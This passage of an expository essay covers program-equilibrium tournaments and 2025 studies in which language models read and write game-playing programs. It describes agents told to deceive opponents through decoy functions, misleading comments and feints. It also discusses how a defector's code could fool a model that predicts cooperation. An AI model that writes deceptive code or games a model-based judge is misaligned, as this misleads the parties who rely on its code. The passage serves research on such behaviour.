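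Multicore's program prevents endless simulation by giving the simulated opponent the text of tit-for-tat instead of the program's own. If the opponent simulates that text, the simulation ends at once. The resulting prediction is reliable only if the opponent responds to both programs in the same way, so a text-matching program could defeat it.

Simulating an opponent was also risky because one entry shut down the tournament software whenever it detected that it was being simulated, which eliminated the simulating program under King's rules. Multicore wrote a replacement for the supplied simulation function so that opponents could not tell a simulation from real play.

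Text tricks were common here too. Filan, who came third, recalls that many entries checked the opponent's code for a phrase that would mean cooperation on its own. One entry cooperated if the opponent's code contained "r = 1", the instruction to cooperate. Another entry's code began with "r = 1 &&", followed by a rule to defect forever after a single defection. The prefix did not affect its moves, but it let the program pass the first entry's test.

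The second-placed program, with 80 points, used stored responses to particular opponents. Several other entries were helpers, which cooperated only with opponents that had certain identification numbers. Four of them helped Multicore, who had not arranged this. According to Multicore's own analysis, helpers accounted for most of the differences among the top programs but did not change the order of the first five. The betting encouraged such entries because, as Filan realised afterwards, an entrant could have submitted programs to help a likely winner and then bet on it.

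The rules for a planned sequel on Manifold ban secret agreements between players. A program that fails to answer scores 0 for that game instead of being disqualified, and its opponent scores 3 regardless of the opponent's move. This reduces the penalty for programming mistakes, but it rewards players who can make an opponent run out of time, a problem Mennen's rules had avoided.

### Whether language models can judge a program from its code

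In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had large language models read and write the programs. Their first experiment, SPARC, tests whether a model can predict a program's moves from its code. It uses 239 strategies that people wrote for the repeated dilemma, averaging 76 lines each. The model has to predict whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The correct answers came from running the programs.

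Names such as "TitForTat" can reveal the answer, so the researchers also tested two altered versions of the code. They removed the comments and strategy names from one, and replaced nearly all names in the other with meaningless strings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the twelve models.

| Model | Original code | Comments and strategy names removed | Nearly all names replaced |
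|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| **Kimi K2, reasoning step by step** | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| **DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step** | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| **GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step** | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| **Mistral Small, reasoning step by step** | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| **Mistral Small, answering at once** | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

The best models clearly did more than recognise names. They were less accurate on the 85 strategies that use random numbers, but some questions about those strategies have no predictable answer. For example, a program that defects with a probability of 5 per cent in each round will complete ten rounds without defecting about 60 per cent of the time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how well current models read code.

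SPARC tests only some of the abilities a conditional cooperator needs. It counts both tit-for-tat and the unconditional cooperator as cooperative because neither defects against a constant cooperator, so a model could score perfectly without being able to tell them apart. The strategies also respond only to their opponents' moves, not their code, so SPARC does not cover the circular case in which each program's move depends on what the other program would do.

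### Programs that language models write for each other

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each run had ten stages. At each stage, each agent described a strategy in words and then turned it into a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds. The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers repeated each pairing ten times.

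Before writing a new program, each agent saw the opponent's program from the previous stage and the results so far. During play, the new program also received the text of the opponent's current program.

The researchers gave the agents three aims. Payoff maximisers aimed only for the highest possible score. Cooperative agents also sought a high score, but without deceiving or harming the opponent, and could defend themselves against exploitation. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent when this was to their advantage, including through how their code looked.

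The agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. Leaving the opponent's coins alone therefore counts as cooperating.

All three kinds of agent generally scored best against cooperative agents. The other two kinds exploited cooperative agents only moderately, and deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used another model, GPT-4o, to classify the programs. In its classifications, cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program, while deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints often. GPT-4o was also given each agent's description of its strategy, which the opponent was not, so the feints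 may have been harder to spot from the code alone.

In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent planned to write a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply, and to hide this with a decoy function and misleading comments. The finished program predicted the opponent's move but contained neither the decoy nor the comments.

The researchers measured how much each program used its opponent's code by tracing where the code's text went inside the program and whether it affected any decisions. Programs used the opponent's code most at the first stage, and this use then fell sharply. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to the opponent's moves. The agents still reacted to each other's code, but they did so when writing the next program. From the second stage on, GPT-4o classified only 9.9 per cent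 of the responses as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

In the one-shot game, a player cannot rewrite a program after seeing the opponent's, and the program has no earlier moves to respond to. The experiment shows that agents often stop checking code during play when they can rely on repetition, but not whether they could write a good conditional cooperator for a single encounter.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful kinds of agent become more common. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers always took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on how common each kind of agent was at the start. The researchers call these end points approximate program equilibria. But the populations contained only three kinds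 of agent, so some other program might have done better.

A smaller experiment came closer to text matching. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, using only simple text analysis. Over 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed mutual cooperation. However, the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and using tit-for-tat if the analysis was inconclusive, and two programs with that fallback would cooperate without recognising any similarity. The instructions also suggested that very short code might deserve cooperation, a rule that an unconditional defector could exploit.

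### Replacing a proof with a judgement

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models as "approximate interpreters" of an opponent's program. A model reads the code and infers what it does, whereas DupocBot would need a formal proof. The paper's procedure improves one player's program at a time.

1. The model o4-mini reads the opponent's code and writes a program in response.
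2. The computer checks the new program for errors and runs it against the opponent's.
3. The model receives the errors and payoffs, and revises its program.
4. After several revisions, the players swap roles, and the model improves the other program in the same way.
5. At the end, the procedure returns the pair of programs with the highest total payoff.

In three coordination games, the programs quickly reached the best outcome. In a harder game, where two players must gather food together, performance varied widely and fell in the later steps. All four tasks were cooperative, so no player could gain at the other's expense. Only the model reads opponents' code, and it does so while writing the programs, so a finished program could not detect from the code that an opponent had since switched to a defector.

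Lin and colleagues justify the approach by arguing that formal verification is impossible for arbitrary programs and fails when programs have trivial differences in their text. The first point matters less than it seems, since DupocBot searches for a proof only up to a limit and defects if it finds none. The second applies to text matching but not to proof search. A stronger argument for judgement is that it can give an answer about code too complicated for a short proof.

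The main drawback of relying on a model's prediction is that the program is no longer guaranteed against exploitation. Suppose a program cooperates whenever a model predicts that its opponent will, and the model is right 88 per cent of the time about cooperators and defectors alike. With the usual payoffs, an unconditional cooperator still does better against this program than a defector, averaging 1.76 to the defector's 1.24. But SPARC measured accuracy on strategies that nobody had written to fool a language model. If a defector's code gets the model to predict cooperation more than 38 per cent of the time, defecting earns more than cooperating.

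Löb's theorem ensures that two copies of DupocBot each find a proof that the other will cooperate, and these proofs lead both to cooperate. The theorem does not ensure cooperation between two programs that instead ask a language model what the other will do. Predictions of mutual cooperation and of mutual defection are then both consistent, as they are for two matchers, though the model might favour cooperation. Neither study tested this case, because none of their programs could consult a language model during play.

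### Testing the theoretical programs

The tournaments and experiments are only indirectly relevant to the theorems about DupocBot and PrudentBot. The entrants who explained their programs used simulation, text checks or random numbers, not proof search. A tournament score also adds up a program's results against whatever programs other people submitted, while a program equilibrium depends on whether anyone can find a better reply to one particular program.

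A researcher could adapt the procedure of Lin and colleagues by fixing ε-grounded FairBot as the opponent in the one-shot dilemma and having a model search for a program that earns more than 2 against it. If the theory is right and ε is small, the model could succeed only by exploiting a flaw in the implementation, such as a clock that reveals whether a simulation is running.

Proof-based programs are harder to test because searching for proofs takes a long time. A reader of Mennen's results suggested that entrants could instead attach statements about their programs, with proofs for the tournament software to check, since checking a proof is much quicker than searching for one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner leave open whether code written by language models could come with such proofs.

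A player would have to write the statement before knowing the opponent. The reader's solution was a self-referential statement that commits a program to cooperate with any program that provably makes the same commitment. But no general test can recognise every equivalent wording of this statement, so players would have to agree on the exact wording beforehand, much as players who use text matching have to agree on a program.
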